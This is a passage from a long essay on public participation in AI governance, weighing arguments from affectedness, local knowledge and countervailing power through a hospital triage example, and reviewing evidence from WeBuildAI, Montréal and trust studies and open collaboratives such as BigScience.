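An AI model with a billion users affects nearly everybody, including people who never use it, so the all-affected principle is not much help in deciding whom to ask. The political theorist Robert Goodin argued in 2007 that nobody can draw up a list of voters from a decision's actual effects, because those effects depend on what the voters decide, which depends on who the voters are. He concluded that everyone whom a decision might possibly affect should have a vote on it, through representatives, and accepted that for many decisions this means everyone in the world. *Democracy and the All-Affected Principle*, a critique, agrees that this is the only coherent reading of the principle, but concludes that it makes the principle useless for setting the boundaries of an electorate.

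Part of the answer is that the principle is narrower than its critics assume. Goodin explains in *Proximity Principle, Adieu* that it identifies who should vote on matters that ought to go to a vote, while separate principles must determine which matters those are. The principle therefore doesn't imply that the whole world should vote on a hospital's software. Goodin also thinks that living near one another only ever mattered because neighbours tend to have more frequent, wide-ranging, deep and certain dealings with each other. Those four features come in degrees, so they can help rank people as well as decide whom to include.

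Other theorists rank people more directly. Mark Warren, in *Equity, Social Justice, and the All-Affected Principle*, ties inclusion to people's essential interests in self-development and self-determination. Angell and Huseby, in *The All Affected Principle*, consider giving people more votes the more a decision affects them. Under a rule that counted only visits, someone with sickle cell disease who comes to the emergency department four times a year would get 16 votes for every one given to a resident who comes once every four years. Angell and Huseby also discuss a proposal by Goodin and Ana Tanasoca, under which everyone gets the same total voting power and divides it among decisions as they like. A patient could then use most of it on decisions about triage and none on decisions about the car park.

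Weighting participants by their stakes answers the objection in theory, but it gives considerable power to whoever measures the stakes. A rougher method may be good enough. *Participatory Approaches in AI Development and Governance* (2024) sorts possible participants by the harm they might suffer and by urgency, legitimacy and power, and includes cancer patients because a wrong output from a diagnostic algorithm could threaten their lives. The hospital could likewise start with patients whose conditions the model handles badly. Choosing participants is much harder for a general-purpose model, because, as *Secondary Stakeholders in AI* (2025) points out, larger systems have more people whose relationship to them is unclear and indirect.

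One objection to wider participation is that people already have a say, because they vote in elections. In *Against “Democratizing AI”*, Himmelreich (2022) opposes the demand that more people be more involved in more decisions about AI. He thinks people can demand democratic control over something when it coerces them, has a pervasive impact on their lives, or organises cooperation between them. States do all of these, but an AI system on its own does not, although it may be part of a tax or insurance system that does. In his view, legislatures should therefore settle broad matters such as performance standards, and experts should settle detailed ones such as which data to train on.

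Himmelreich adds that wider participation duplicates institutions that already exist and uses so many resources that it creates injustices of its own. He also expects it to produce moral oversights and doesn't think it is the right kind of response to the injustices that motivate it. He would rather make the administrative and executive parts of government more democratic.

Much of this seems right. A public hospital answers to a health ministry, the ministry answers to parliament, and a referendum on every software setting would be absurd. But the triage case doesn't fit the division between broad and detailed decisions. Setting the cut-off is about as detailed as a decision can be, since it is a single number in a settings file, yet it determines whether the hospital misses four very ill people a day or one.

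Lin, in *“Democratizing AI” and the Concern of Algorithmic Injustice*, has two other replies. The first is that elected governments do not represent everyone equally well. Lin cites US research which found that policy favours industry and the richest people over the working and middle classes. The second is that Himmelreich's case is mainly against democracy as competitive elections or adding up votes, so it has less force against small groups that study and discuss a question before making recommendations. Zimmermann, Zeppa and colleagues (2025), in *Don’t Give Up on Democratizing AI for the Wrong Reasons*, identify eight sceptical arguments that they consider plausible but mistaken, though they grant that democratisation may have drawbacks.

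Voters often don't know what their governments buy, which is a practical problem with relying on elections. Zimmermann, in *How to really democratize AI*, gives the example of police software from the American company Palantir, which several German states use under bland names such as HessenData and VeRA. Himmelreich could fairly answer that this is a fault in the executive, the part of government he wants to reform. He has a weaker answer for people affected by decisions in countries where they can't vote. Dahl recalled a friend in Latin America who suggested, half seriously, that people there should vote in US elections because the results affected them so much. A patient in Nairobi might say the same about the rules for an AI company in California, which is one reason some people propose a global citizens' assembly.

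If its premises hold, the argument from affectedness gives patients the strongest claim to a say, especially those the model is likely to miss. The nurses also have a good claim, because the model changes their work and they may have to answer for its mistakes. The engineers have little claim on this basis, but they may have a claim for some other reason. *Thought Experiments for Conceptual Work* (2026) describes an alien who has been elected by the people of Earth to make policy but is not affected by anything on Earth. It would be odd to ignore the alien's views, so being affected can't be the only reason for having a say.

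The argument supports at least a right to be heard, and also a vote, perhaps a weighted one, where the hospital can identify the people with most at stake. It does not support giving each of them a veto, because the man with the broken wrist could then block the low cut-off, the sickle cell patients could block the high one, and the hospital would have to continue with whatever it did before.

### Knowledge

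The argument from knowledge depends on results:

1. People who work with an AI system, or live with its effects, know things about its setting that developers miss.
2. This knowledge changes the design for the better.
3. Developers will not get it reliably unless those people share in the decisions.

There are some good examples of such knowledge. In a manufacturing project described by Elmqvist and colleagues, factory workers rejected augmented-reality glasses, which overlay information on what the wearer sees, and chose a display on the table. In another project, Wikipedia editors preferred tools that support their judgement to tools that would replace it. *Power to the People?* (Birhane, Isaac and colleagues, 2022) mentions a project that hired young former gang members to interpret Twitter posts that outsiders could easily misread.

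Outsiders can also be uninformed. An algorithm that many American hospitals used gave Black patients fewer resources than equally sick white patients, and Lin cites it as a case of algorithmic injustice. Researchers exposed the disparity in 2019 by comparing the algorithm's scores with medical records, and found that it used past spending on a patient as a stand-in for illness. Patients and nurses had not exposed the disparity, and could hardly have seen the pattern from individual cases.

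But the records don't show what the nurses know about late readings, so an audit of the records would miss it too. This knowledge is useful even if the nurses don't understand how the model works. A statistician can supply the statistical knowledge they lack, so that gap doesn't justify leaving them out.

Some defenders of democracy go further and claim that a large group of ordinary people will judge better than a few experts. They usually rely on the jury theorem of the Marquis de Condorcet, an eighteenth-century mathematician. If each of *n* people (an odd number) independently has a chance *p* of picking the correct one of two options, the chance that the majority is correct is

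P(*n*) = Σ C(*n*, *k*) *p*ᵏ (1 − *p*)ⁿ⁻ᵏ, summing over every *k* greater than *n*/2.

Here C(*n*, *k*) is the number of ways to choose *k* people out of *n*. With *p* at 60 per cent, a majority of 11 people is right about 75 per cent of the time, and a majority of 101 about 98 per cent. But if each person is more likely to be wrong than right, a large group does much worse than one person alone. With *p* at 40 per cent, a majority of 101 is right only 2 per cent of the time.

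Steingrüber and Baum point out that real voters almost never meet the theorem's conditions. Nurses on the same ward, for instance, learn from one another, so their judgements are not independent. Weaker versions of the theorem fit real groups better, but they also apply to panels of experts. The theorem also assumes that there is a correct answer. The question of whether nurses take readings late has one, but the question of how long a man with a broken wrist should wait to reduce a stranger's risk may not.

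That distinction also helps when the input is contradictory. *Stakeholder Participation for Responsible AI Development* (2025) describes conflicts between stakeholders' goals as common in AI systems, and the hospital has at least two such conflicts. If the sickle cell group gives the low cut-off 9 points out of 10 and the nurses give it 3, the average is 6, which looks like mild approval, a view neither group holds. Bao, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *AI Alignment Breaks at the Edge*, warn that averaging hides this sort of disagreement, in which people with a legitimate stake judge the same output by different values. It is better to separate the disputes. The hospital can test the nurses' claim by timing the readings for a month. No test will settle how to trade waiting against risk, but the hospital can at least make that choice knowing what the disagreement is about.

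The evidence that outsiders' knowledge improves AI is narrower than its advocates suggest. *Co-Producing AI* (2025) cites studies suggesting that frontline users can improve performance on a task and uncover risks that developers don't see. In the factory project, workers helped design the physical and visual interfaces, but the researchers alone chose the AI methods. The project shows that users' knowledge changes how people work with a model, but it is weak evidence that this knowledge makes the model more accurate.

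Probably the most serious objection to the knowledge argument is that an engineer could accept it and still conclude that the hospital only needs good interviews. The objection partly succeeds, because a developer can learn many facts about a workplace from a well-run interview. Birhane and colleagues recount that American companies used participatory design in much this way in the 1970s and 1980s, and got somewhat better office products without giving anyone much power.

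Interviews and user tests work less well when the people consulted know that the hospital should do something other than use the model. Birhane and colleagues note that user feedback and focus groups can improve a product but don't let people ask whether it should exist. A nurse might think that a second nurse at the door would find more of the ten patients than the model does, but user tests of the model don't include that option. *Which Humans?* (2025), which discusses software for child welfare decisions, recommends that developers start from the problem, working with caseworkers, foster families and young people in care, and consider solutions without AI.

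People may also hold back what they know. A nurse who tells a manager that the ward takes readings late is admitting a breach of procedure, and might not speak up without some protection.

The knowledge argument most clearly supports giving the nurses a say. It also supports giving patients a say on matters such as how an attack of sickle cell disease begins, and the engineers have a strong claim because they know how the model fails. The argument justifies a right to be heard early enough to change the plan, and again as conditions change, but not a general vote, because a hospital can use what people know without holding one.

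First-hand knowledge may justify one kind of veto. A nurse who sees a patient turning grey knows something an AI system's score leaves out, and should be able to override the score for that patient. The hospital should check afterwards whether overrides help, since they can also bring back old prejudices about which patients exaggerate.

### Countervailing power

In 1952 the economist John Kenneth Galbraith used the phrase "countervailing power" for the way in which strong unions and large buyers can hold big companies in check. The argument for participation runs as follows:

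1. Organisations that build or buy AI have interests that can conflict with those of the people it affects.
2. Only groups with independent standing can check them. Such a group has its own money and information, and rights that the organisation can't withdraw.
3. These groups will use their standing on behalf of affected people.

Hospital staff want patients to live, so it seems unfair to cast a hospital as an opponent, but it can still have conflicts of interest. If the ministry ranks hospitals by average waiting time, managers have a reason to choose the high cut-off whatever the sickle cell group says. Delay is also a fair concern, because people may die if unions and associations spend a year negotiating over a model that finds more of the ten.

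Good intentions can also do unexpected harm. Fung and Gray cite a case from Botswana, described by Emma Saunders-Hastings and Rob Reich, in which the Bill and Melinda Gates Foundation gave about $100 million for AIDS treatment and care. Deaths from AIDS fell significantly, but infant mortality rose and maternal mortality rose sharply. Some critics think the well-paid AIDS work drew doctors and nurses away from primary care. The people affected had little opportunity to influence the foundation. The cause is debatable, and local people might not have foreseen the problem, but they would have had good reason to raise it once clinics began to lose staff.

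Himmelreich's point about existing institutions applies to the claim that only independent groups can check an organisation. Courts, regulators and legislatures already do this with more authority than any association has, but they usually need someone to bring them a case. The philosopher Thomas Christiano, in Fung and Gray's summary, explains why individuals are badly placed to do so. People with more at stake often have worse alternatives, so those with the most to lose tend to have the least bargaining power. A patient in severe pain can't threaten to go elsewhere, but a union or patients' association can hire a lawyer and wait. *Participatory AI: Forging Shared Frameworks for Action* (Davies, Colom and colleagues, 2025) adds that workers, consumer associations and civil society groups are often the first to encounter the harms of AI, and can put pressure on an organisation's reputation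 and its compliance with the law.

Advocates sometimes claim more than they can show. In the Stanford Social Innovation Review, Lina Srivastava argues that leaving AI to companies leads towards "societal collapse", and that funders should invest in cooperatives and collectives instead. Srivastava names many organisations that deserve support but gives no example of one getting a company to change a system.

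On the other side, *AI Narrative Breakdown. A Critical Assessment of Power and Promise* (2026) calls the democratisation of large language models illusory and compares large AI to nuclear power, which only powerful central bodies can operate. But the comparison leaves room for public participation, because restraining a technology takes much less expertise than operating it. In 1978 Austrian voters stopped a finished nuclear plant at Zwentendorf from opening, though hardly any of them could have run it.

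Independent groups may also fail to speak for the people they claim to represent. The nurses' union exists to protect nurses, so it might oppose a good model that threatened their jobs. The patients' association may take money from the supplier. Birhane and colleagues warn that the people participation leaves out are typically the worst-off, such as those who have little time, read poorly or don't belong to the right networks. They also warn that the word "community" can hide differences of power within a group.

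How representative a group needs to be depends on what it does. An association that finds a fault in the model needs to be independent, but it doesn't need to be representative, because others can check the fault for themselves. If an association votes on the cut-off, its members should also be able to see who funds it and remove its leaders, and the hospital should not treat it as speaking for people who have never heard of it.

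More troubling, participation might make matters worse by lending legitimacy to a bad system. Birhane and colleagues recall that British administrators in 1920s Africa ruled through local chiefs. The arrangement looked like participation in government, but it helped the colonial authorities enforce their own rules. *The urban right to AI* (2026) describes a milder modern form, in which organisations adopt the community input they like while keeping control of the agenda. At the hospital, patients might hold a few seats on a committee and lose every vote, yet when the model later misses someone, the family may hear that patients helped design it.

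This has no complete answer, but committee members are safer if they can publish their disagreement and resign without losing anything. Birhane and colleagues count refusal and silent protest as forms of participation. If the hospital won't accept such terms, the patients' association would probably do better campaigning from outside.

If its premises hold, this argument supports organisations, and supports patients and nurses mainly as members of them. Patients need that support more, because most of them visit the hospital once and never meet each other. The supplier's engineers already have an organisation's backing, although an engineer whose employer ignores a fault may also need protection.

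If the hospital may have reasons to ignore what people tell it, as this argument assumes, a right to be heard is not enough. People also need rights to information and the power to stop certain decisions, such as switching the model on or changing the cut-off. But a permanent veto could keep the hospital's current system in place, and that system also misses very ill people. A power to delay the model until an independent reviewer has reported would keep most of the benefit with less risk.

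### What participation cannot replace

*Power to the People?* (2022) has seven authors, six of whom worked at Google or its sister company DeepMind when it appeared, so its warnings about corporate misuse came largely from inside the industry. Birhane and colleagues want participation in AI development to grow, especially among people at the margins of society, and they accept that the public has knowledge and interests that developers need. But they argue that activities convened by a company cannot replace democratic politics, and that elected institutions and laws are better suited to some rules, particularly those the state will enforce by coercion. This brings them closer to Himmelreich, though they want participation as well as law.

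They say less about expert safety work, but the same reasoning applies to it, because they treat technical and local knowledge as distinct and hold that a project needs both. Even if the patients' panel unanimously approved the low cut-off, the model might still fail on small children because the training data included few of them. That failure would show up in testing but probably not in a discussion. The EU's AI Act classes emergency patient triage as a high-risk use, and a supplier can't escape its duties under the Act by showing that patients liked the product.

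Birhane and colleagues also admit that the benefits of participation are hard to measure. Many are gradual and intangible, such as a sense of empowerment, and they suggest that the measures may be at fault. That may be true of empowerment, but it is also convenient for advocates to believe. The hospital can count how many of the ten patients staff miss before and after the nurses' changes. If the number doesn't fall, the case for listening to the nurses because of what they know becomes weaker. The argument that patients should have a say because the model affects them would be unchanged, since it doesn't depend on better results.

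Steingrüber and Baum conclude that experts and the public may each be insufficient on their own. They divide the work into identifying the relevant reasons, weighing them, and combining them into a rule, and different people could take each step. Patients and nurses could list what matters to them, and doctors could add what they had missed. A joint panel could then weigh missed illness against longer waits, and engineers could turn its answer into a cut-off and test it. A regulator could set a minimum standard by forbidding any setting that misses more than, say, three of the ten, which would rule out the high cut-off before the panel met. But how many missed patients are too many is also partly a question of values, so patients could reasonably ask for a say in that standard.

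## Trust and trustworthiness: what participation has been shown to improve

Patients who help set the cut-off on a hospital's triage model may come to trust it more, and the model may also get better at finding people who are dangerously ill. Advocates of participation often promise both, but either can happen without the other. Trust is a person's willingness to rely on a system, while trustworthiness is the set of qualities that justify relying on it. Researchers can measure trust by asking people or watching what they do, but they have to examine the system to measure trustworthiness.

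*Understanding AI Trustworthiness* (Mehrotra, Huang and colleagues, 2025), a review of 43 papers from two AI ethics conferences, notes that some scholars treat trustworthiness as an attribute of the system and others as something users perceive. The first definition is more useful for judging what participation achieves, because under the second a company could make a system more trustworthy with a good advertising campaign.

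People trust some bad systems. Mehrotra and colleagues cite a 2023 study in which laypeople often trusted ChatGPT too much on simulated legal cases, when it was much weaker than it is now. In a German experiment, reported in *The importance of effectiveness versus transparency and stakeholder involvement…*, König, Felfeli and colleagues (2022) asked 2,661 people to choose repeatedly between two algorithms and no algorithm. Some saw only tools that would catch 5 to 15 per cent of burglaries or skin cancers, and others saw only tools that would catch 85 to 95 per cent. The first group was no more inclined than the second to reject the tools, though few people know what a normal rate would be. A skin cancer tool that misses at least 85 cancers in 100 would be dangerous if patients were reassured by a clear result.

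Clear cases of a good system that people distrusted are harder to find. Boston dropped software for setting school start times after the community objected, although its developers had designed it to reduce racial disparities. *WeBuildAI* (Lee, Kusbit and colleagues, 2019) attributes this to the developers' neglect of other values and constraints that mattered to the people concerned. The system may have been good by the developers' measure of fairness but bad by the families', so the city may have been right to reject it. A clearer case would be nurses who, because their previous triage model was useless, ignore a new one that finds nine of the ten sickest patients.

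### Why participation might produce both

Advocates argue that participation makes a system more trustworthy mainly because participants notice problems that developers miss, and the developers then fix them. They argue that it also increases participants' trust, because people who have helped to build a system understand it better and have seen their views affect it. Research on procedural justice, which König and colleagues summarise, also finds that people will accept decisions they dislike if they think the process was fair. Advocates further claim that other people will trust the system because someone like them helped to build it.

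Any of these steps can fail independently. If the patients on the hospital's panel give bad advice and the engineers follow it, the patients may trust the model more even as it gets worse. If the patients find a serious fault that the hospital won't fix, the model stays the same and they ought to trust it less.

Magana Arango and Shilton (2025), in *Frameworks, Methods and Shared Tasks*, tried to connect participation to both trust and trustworthiness by examining 95 projects. They searched Google Scholar, Google and YouTube in English and Spanish for work from 2017 to 2024 that involved people beyond the core research team. They stopped when new projects no longer added a region, a method or a theoretical approach. The collection is varied but, like the atlas of 131 projects, not representative. North America and Europe account for 52 per cent of the projects, while only seven projects come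 from Africa and six from Latin America, despite the Spanish search terms. The most common methods were workshops and working groups, at 14 per cent, followed by interviews at 12 per cent, crowdsourcing at 7 per cent and surveys at 4 per cent.

Fifty-seven of the projects were described in enough detail to match their methods to stages of the AI lifecycle. Magana Arango and Shilton call the work participants and developers do together at each stage a "shared task", and suggest how each task could improve trust and trustworthiness. When participants help collect and label data, they learn what the data include and leave out, and developers can better spot bias. During Hurricane Dorian, for example, first responders labelled social media posts and assessed in real time how accurately a model classified them. When participants help audit a system, they learn how often and in what ways it fails,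 and developers learn which outputs people find unacceptable.

These mechanisms are plausible, but Magana Arango and Shilton arrived at the map by reasoning. They did not compare people's trust before and after a project or check whether the systems improved, and they call the relationship between participation and trustworthiness "complex and unproven".

Nearly everything on the trust side of the map is a kind of knowledge, and knowledge can lower trust. A patient who learns that the triage model misses four of the ten sickest people has a good reason to rely on it less. *Artificial Intelligence in Government* (2025), a survey experiment on the use of AI for welfare, tax and bail decisions, found that hearing about efficiency gains raised people's trust in government but lowered their sense of control, and that trust fell once they also heard about the risks. That fall in trust is a good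 outcome if the risks are real. Participation would do more good by making people's trust match how trustworthy the system is than by simply increasing it.

Magana Arango and Shilton also doubt that participants' trust spreads to the wider public, except perhaps indirectly, which makes participation an inefficient way to build trust. If 20 patients spend four weekends with the triage model, the 200 people the hospital sees the next day will still never have heard of them. Those 200 would benefit from a better model even without knowing about the panel, so participation's effect on trustworthiness seems more important than its effect on trust.

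### A charity's algorithm that votes on participants' behalf

One of the 95 projects, WeBuildAI, did measure what its algorithm would do. Lee and colleagues worked for a year with 412 Food Rescue, a charity in Pittsburgh. Shops and other donors call the charity when they have food that will soon expire. A dispatcher on its staff picks an organisation to receive the food, such as a food pantry or a shelter, and a volunteer drives it there. Dispatchers could have more than 100 donations to assign on a busy day and tended to pick organisations that came to mind, so 20 per cent of the organisations received 70 per cent of the donations. The charity wanted an algorithm to lighten the work and spread the food more fairly. But sending food to the neediest places might mean longer drives, and the staff weren't sure how to balance need against distance.

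The researchers recruited three staff members and people from eight recipient organisations, six donors and six volunteer households. In the first session, each participant answered 40 to 50 questions, each asking which of two invented recipients should get a donation. The recipients differed in travel time, size, local income, poverty, access to fresh food, and how much they had received lately.

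From these answers a computer learned a model of each participant's preferences. The model scores a recipient by multiplying each factor by a weight and adding up the results:

score = β₁ × travel time + β₂ × poverty rate + … 

Suppose a participant's weights are −3 for travel time and 5 for poverty, with both factors on a scale from 0 to 1. A fairly close recipient (0.2) in a moderately poor area (0.4) scores −0.6 + 2.0 = 1.4. A more distant one (0.5) in a poorer area (0.7) scores −1.5 + 3.5 = 2.0, so the model picks the second. The computer adjusts the weights until the scores fit the participant's choices as well as possible. It allows for some inconsistency, since people waver most when two options have similar scores.

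In a second session participants could write their own scoring rules. Fifteen of them later compared their rule with the learned model, without knowing which was which, and ten chose the learned model as the one that better represented them. On 50 new questions, the learned models predicted participants' answers correctly about 83 per cent of the time on average and the written rules about 78 per cent, though one learned model was right only 56 per cent of the time, barely better than chance. Participants had more control than people usually have over a stand-in, because they could inspect and retrain their models. Thirteen answered another 50 to 100 questions to retrain theirs.

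How people were asked also affected their answers. One staff member's written rule favoured poor areas, but when she compared pairs of recipients, she thought about daily logistics and gave more weight to travel time. She kept the model based on her comparisons because she thought it was closer to what mattered in practice. It isn't clear that this model reflected her opinion better than the written rule did, and an organiser who preferred one result could make it more likely by choosing how to ask.

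When a donation arrives, every participant's model ranks the available recipients, and the system combines the rankings with a Borda count. With three recipients, a first place earns two points, a second place one and a last place none. Suppose three models rank recipients A, B and C as follows:

| | First (2 points) | Second (1 point) | Third (0 points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model 1 | A | B | C |
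| Model 2 | B | C | A |
| Model 3 | B | A | C |

A gets 2 + 0 + 1 = 3 points, B gets 1 + 2 + 2 = 5, and C gets 0 + 1 + 0 = 1, so B wins. If the first model has a weight of *w* and the others stay at 1, A has 2*w* + 1 points and B has *w* + 4, so A wins whenever *w* is greater than 3. Setting the weights is therefore a governance decision, because it can change where the food goes even when nobody changes their ranking.

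Almost all participants wanted unequal weights. Averaging their suggestions gave staff 46 per cent of the votes, recipient organisations 24, volunteers 19 and donors 11. Because only three staff members took part, each staff member's model counted about five times as much as one from a recipient organisation. If model 1 belonged to a staff member and the other two to food pantries, A would win by about 11 points to 9. Participants reasoned that staff knew the whole operation, and even the donors thought that donors should count least. This reasoning is sensible, but the resulting weights give the most power to staff, whose uneven decisions the algorithm was meant to correct.

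The people who eat the food had no model, because the charity had no contact details for them and the researchers thought these people knew too little about how the donations worked. Employees of the recipient organisations spoke for them instead. All but one of the participants were white. Choosing voters by who was affected, rather than by who knew the operation, would have produced a very different group.

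Under the Borda count, removing one option can also change which of the others wins. If model 1 has a weight of 2.5, B beats A by 6.5 points to 6. Suppose C closes for the day and the models rank only A and B. A now wins by 2.5 to 2, although no model has changed its ranking of A and B. Researchers are still working on better ways to combine such models, and *The End Justifies the Mean* (2026) proposes a rule meant to be proportional over a sequence of decisions.

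### What the food algorithm improved

Lee and colleagues ran the finished algorithm on records of 1,760 donations from five months of 2018 and compared its choices with the dispatchers'.

| Measure | Dispatchers | Participants' algorithm |
|---|---|---|
| Inequality between recipients (Gini index: 0 if all receive the same, 100 if one receives everything) | 68 | 42 |
| Share of donations going to the half of recipients that received least | about 5% | about 20% |
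| Median number of donations per recipient | 2 | 4 |
| Median poverty rate where the food went | 18.3% | 21.6% |
| Median distance | 6.15 miles | 5.5 miles |

The algorithm spread the food more evenly than dispatchers choosing from memory had, sent more of it to poor areas, and slightly shortened the drives. The feared conflict between fairness and efficiency hardly appeared, probably because the dispatchers had not been achieving the best possible result on either.

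Participation may not be the cause of these improvements. Lee and colleagues also tried picking recipients at random, which gave a Gini index of 32, more equal than the participants' algorithm, though it did not favour poor areas. Any algorithm that considers all the recipients will tend to spread donations more widely than a busy person who remembers a few. A simple formula written by the charity's staff, using distance, poverty and the weeks since the last donation, might have done as well. A fair test would compare an algorithm that uses the participants' models with one that developers or staff built alone. The researchers instead compared theirs with human dispatchers and random selection. They could have learned something about the effect of participation, with little extra work, by running the same donations through the three staff models alone.

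The test was also a simulation. It compared dispatchers' records of where food went with where the algorithm would have sent it if every organisation had accepted it and a volunteer had been free to drive. The researchers excluded organisations that were closed or didn't take that type of food, but they could not reproduce every difficulty a dispatcher faces. In use, the system would show dispatchers its top twelve recipients and let them choose, so the real gains would depend on how often they followed its recommendations.

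The evidence on trust comes from interviews. All the interviewees said that including several groups made the algorithm and the food charity seem fairer and more trustworthy, and some wanted to do more for the charity afterwards. But the study had no comparison group, and the interviewees were volunteers who had spent hours with friendly researchers. One donor considered the algorithm fair because he had come to know and trust the people building it. Knowing them is a reasonable basis for trust, but other donors and the people who eat the food don't know them.

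One volunteer's trust in the charity fell after she saw from the average models for each group that the staff gave much less weight to poverty and access to food than she did. She still trusted the algorithm, partly because a person would make the final choice. The staff had assumed that volunteers cared most about short drives, but they learned from the volunteers' models that many didn't. Correcting such an assumption could improve the service even if the charity never used the algorithm.

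### Participatory models against ordinary ones

The most careful comparison is still Anthropic's 2023 experiment, in which a model trained on the public's principles showed slightly less bias than a matching model trained on the company's own principles, and was no less capable.

A project in Montréal has since compared an image generator before and after training on community data. Over two years, 30 community organisations helped produce 37,710 comparisons between pictures of public spaces, using six criteria drawn from 634 concepts the communities had defined. *The urban right to AI*, a doctoral thesis on the project, used these comparisons to adjust Stable Diffusion XL, a general-purpose image model, so that it became more likely to produce the kind of picture people preferred. At a workshop, residents then made 2,100 judgements between the adjusted model and the original. They favoured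 the adjusted model 700 times and the original 300 times, and were neutral 1,100 times.

When residents had a preference, they therefore chose the adjusted model 70 per cent of the time, but more than half of all judgements favoured neither model. The thesis treats these neutral answers as a sign that the question needs discussion. This may be right, although some residents may have seen little difference. As with the food algorithm, the comparison does not isolate the effect of participation, because the original model had no extra training. Adding a third model, with the same amount of training on comparisons by paid workers who had never been to Montréal, would show whether the community organisations made the difference or whether any such training would have helped.

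### What people who did not take part think

Most people will never join a panel and will at most hear that others did. König and colleagues tested how much stakeholder involvement matters to people who don't take part. The algorithms in their experiments differed in cost, accuracy and transparency, and in whether stakeholders had no part in the design, gave opinions on it, or were asked to consent to the algorithm's use. People were somewhat more likely to choose an algorithm if stakeholders had been involved, but accuracy mattered much more. Transparency also mattered more than involvement, though people would give it up for an algorithm that caught about 4 to 6 more cases in every 100.

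It made no difference whether stakeholders gave opinions or consent. This is awkward for advocates of participation, because the two differ roughly as consultation differs from influence. If the public gives the same credit for both, an organisation that only wants approval has no reason to share power, and participation-washing will work about as well as real participation. However, the experiments asked people to imagine an algorithm that had not yet harmed them. König and colleagues expect that people might care more about accountability once an algorithm has treated them badly.

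American results suggest that people might instead want an explanation, notice and a chance of a hearing, and a human involved in the decision. In *What Do People Want From Algorithms?*, Haim and Yogev (2025) showed 1,213 adults five proposals each for government algorithms with randomly varied features, and proposals with these features were more acceptable. They had expected stakeholder engagement to help as well, but they do not include it among the features they recommend. A benefit claimant may well care more about whether someone will listen when the tool makes a mistake in her case than about whether other claimants helped to design it.

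Hearing other people's reasons can also change how people see a decision that goes against them. *AI and Collective Decisions* (Fulay, 2026) describes a randomised experiment with 181 people in which an AI interviewer collected personal experiences of policy issues and a visual display showed them alongside predicted support for each policy. All participants faced decisions that went against their preferences, but those who used the display saw the decisions as more legitimate, trusted the process more and understood other people's views better. The experiment concerned decisions made with AI's help rather than decisions about AI, but the method could easily suit a panel on a triage model. It also shows that an organisation can raise trust without changing the decision, which is useful when the decision is right but creates a risk that people will accept a wrong one.

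*Trust by Context, Not by Design?* (Wildemann and Ambach, 2026) measured what people in Switzerland did as well as what they said. The researchers built a chatbot that answers questions about upcoming ballots, and asked 205 residents who had tried it to donate their anonymised conversations to train an open-source AI model. Some saw a label summarising where the data would go and how it would be protected, some got a dashboard for limiting its use, some got both, and the rest got neither. Overall, 91.7 per cent donated, and neither feature made a significant difference.

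So many people were willing to donate that there was hardly any room for an increase, and the null result may not hold for a company that people trust less. The dashboard did make participants feel more in control, and they used it to restrict what could happen to their data. This is a benefit even if it produced no extra donations. But control over their own conversations gave people little say in the model, because they could not decide what it was for.

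Studies like these are easier to run, and more common, than studies of whether participation changes decisions. Wildemann and Ambach cite a 2025 review in which Sieber and colleagues examined more than 3,000 articles on public involvement and found limited research on how it affects people's influence over decisions.

### Testing by people who are not experts

Members of the public can also look for faults in systems that others have built. At the DEF CON security conference in 2023, an exercise with US government support invited security experts and a more varied group of guests to make large language models produce errors. Magana Arango and Shilton include it as an example of participatory auditing. Researchers and civil rights organisations designed the Algorithmic Equity Toolkit for people without technical training who want to question a system their local government uses and argue for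 a policy on it (Katell, Young and colleagues, 2019, *An Algorithmic Equity Toolkit for Technology Audits by Community Advocates and Activists*).

Testers can find a fault without being able to correct it, so public testing makes a system more trustworthy only if developers act on the results. Participants at an event such as DEF CON have to rely on companies to do so. The toolkit's users can also take what they find to a council or a newspaper, and a council can refuse to buy the system.

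Magana Arango and Shilton report no comparison for either project, such as one between groups with and without the toolkit, or between public and professional testers given the same time. A comparison of testers should count the new faults each group finds as well as its total. Suppose professionals find 80 faults in the triage model and a group of patients finds 60, of which 40 are new. The patients found fewer faults, but they raised the number of known faults from 80 to 120. If only five of their 60 were new, the hospital would probably do better to hire more professionals, unless those five were the faults most likely to cause deaths.

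## Volunteer communities that open AI work to people from outside technology

Since about 2019, several volunteer communities have invited lawyers, librarians and campaigners to join programmers in building AI models, handbooks and chatbots. People who build these for themselves don't have to rely on a company to correct faults in them. An open AI collaborative is a largely volunteer community, open to anyone, that builds AI models, tools or practices in public. The Mozilla Foundation, the non-profit behind the Firefox browser, says members bring their experience of living and working with algorithms as well as their expertise.

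Publishing code or a finished model doesn't make a project collaborative. For *A Cartography of Open Collaboration in Open Source AI* (2025), Linåker, Osborne and colleagues interviewed 17 developers from 14 projects that release their language models. They found that companies such as Meta involved few outsiders before release. Anyone who accepted Meta's licence could then adapt its Llama models to another language, but Meta alone had decided what went into them.

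People who do unpaid crowd labour, which Sloane and colleagues class as "participation as work", can't choose the task or see what becomes of it. Members of a collaborative can at least see the whole project and propose work of their own. The two kinds of participation can overlap. Members of SpeakLeash, a Polish community, have given more than 60,000 answers to surveys about toxic text, while its founders make the critical decisions about training its models. A member who only answers surveys is doing much the same as a crowd worker, although SpeakLeash also lets members start projects.

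### Three communities and their hosts

*Towards Openness Beyond Open Access* (Ding, Akiki and colleagues, 2023) compares three collaboratives that kept good public records and held open meetings. It draws on those records and on interviews with community leaders about how newcomers discover a group, join it, contribute and come to lead.

| | BigScience | The Turing Way | Mozilla Festival's Trustworthy AI Working Group |
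|---|---|---|---|
| What members made | BLOOM, a multilingual language model | A handbook on open and responsible data science | Over 20 projects, including a feminist dictionary of AI |
| Size | Over 1,000 volunteers | Over 400 co-authors | Over 400 members |
| Timetable | May 2021 to July 2022 | Since 2019, with no end date | Since 2020, in yearly rounds that lead up to the festival |
| Host | Hugging Face, a company that runs the main website for sharing open models | The Alan Turing Institute, Britain's national institute for data science and AI | Mozilla |

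Akiki, Pistilli and colleagues (2022), in *BigScience*, trace the BigScience project to talks between Hugging Face and the two French public bodies that built and ran Jean Zay, a supercomputer with close to 2,700 graphics processors. A public grant gave the volunteers computing time they could never have bought, but it also gave them a deadline. Ideally they would have agreed rules for handling data, then chosen sources, then prepared and analysed the texts. Because the machine was available only at certain times, they had to do much of this in parallel, with mixed success.

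Mozilla's group began as a pilot for the "technical community". Cabunoc Mayes, who led Mozilla's strategy for developers, announced it and said that another group for civil society was being developed. Mozilla later wanted the two to work together. MozFest's *Trustworthy AI Working Groups* invites "expert AI Builders" to work alongside "highly engaged Civil Society Actors", such as artists, journalists and activists, although this wording describes only the builders as experts.

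### Finding a community and joining it

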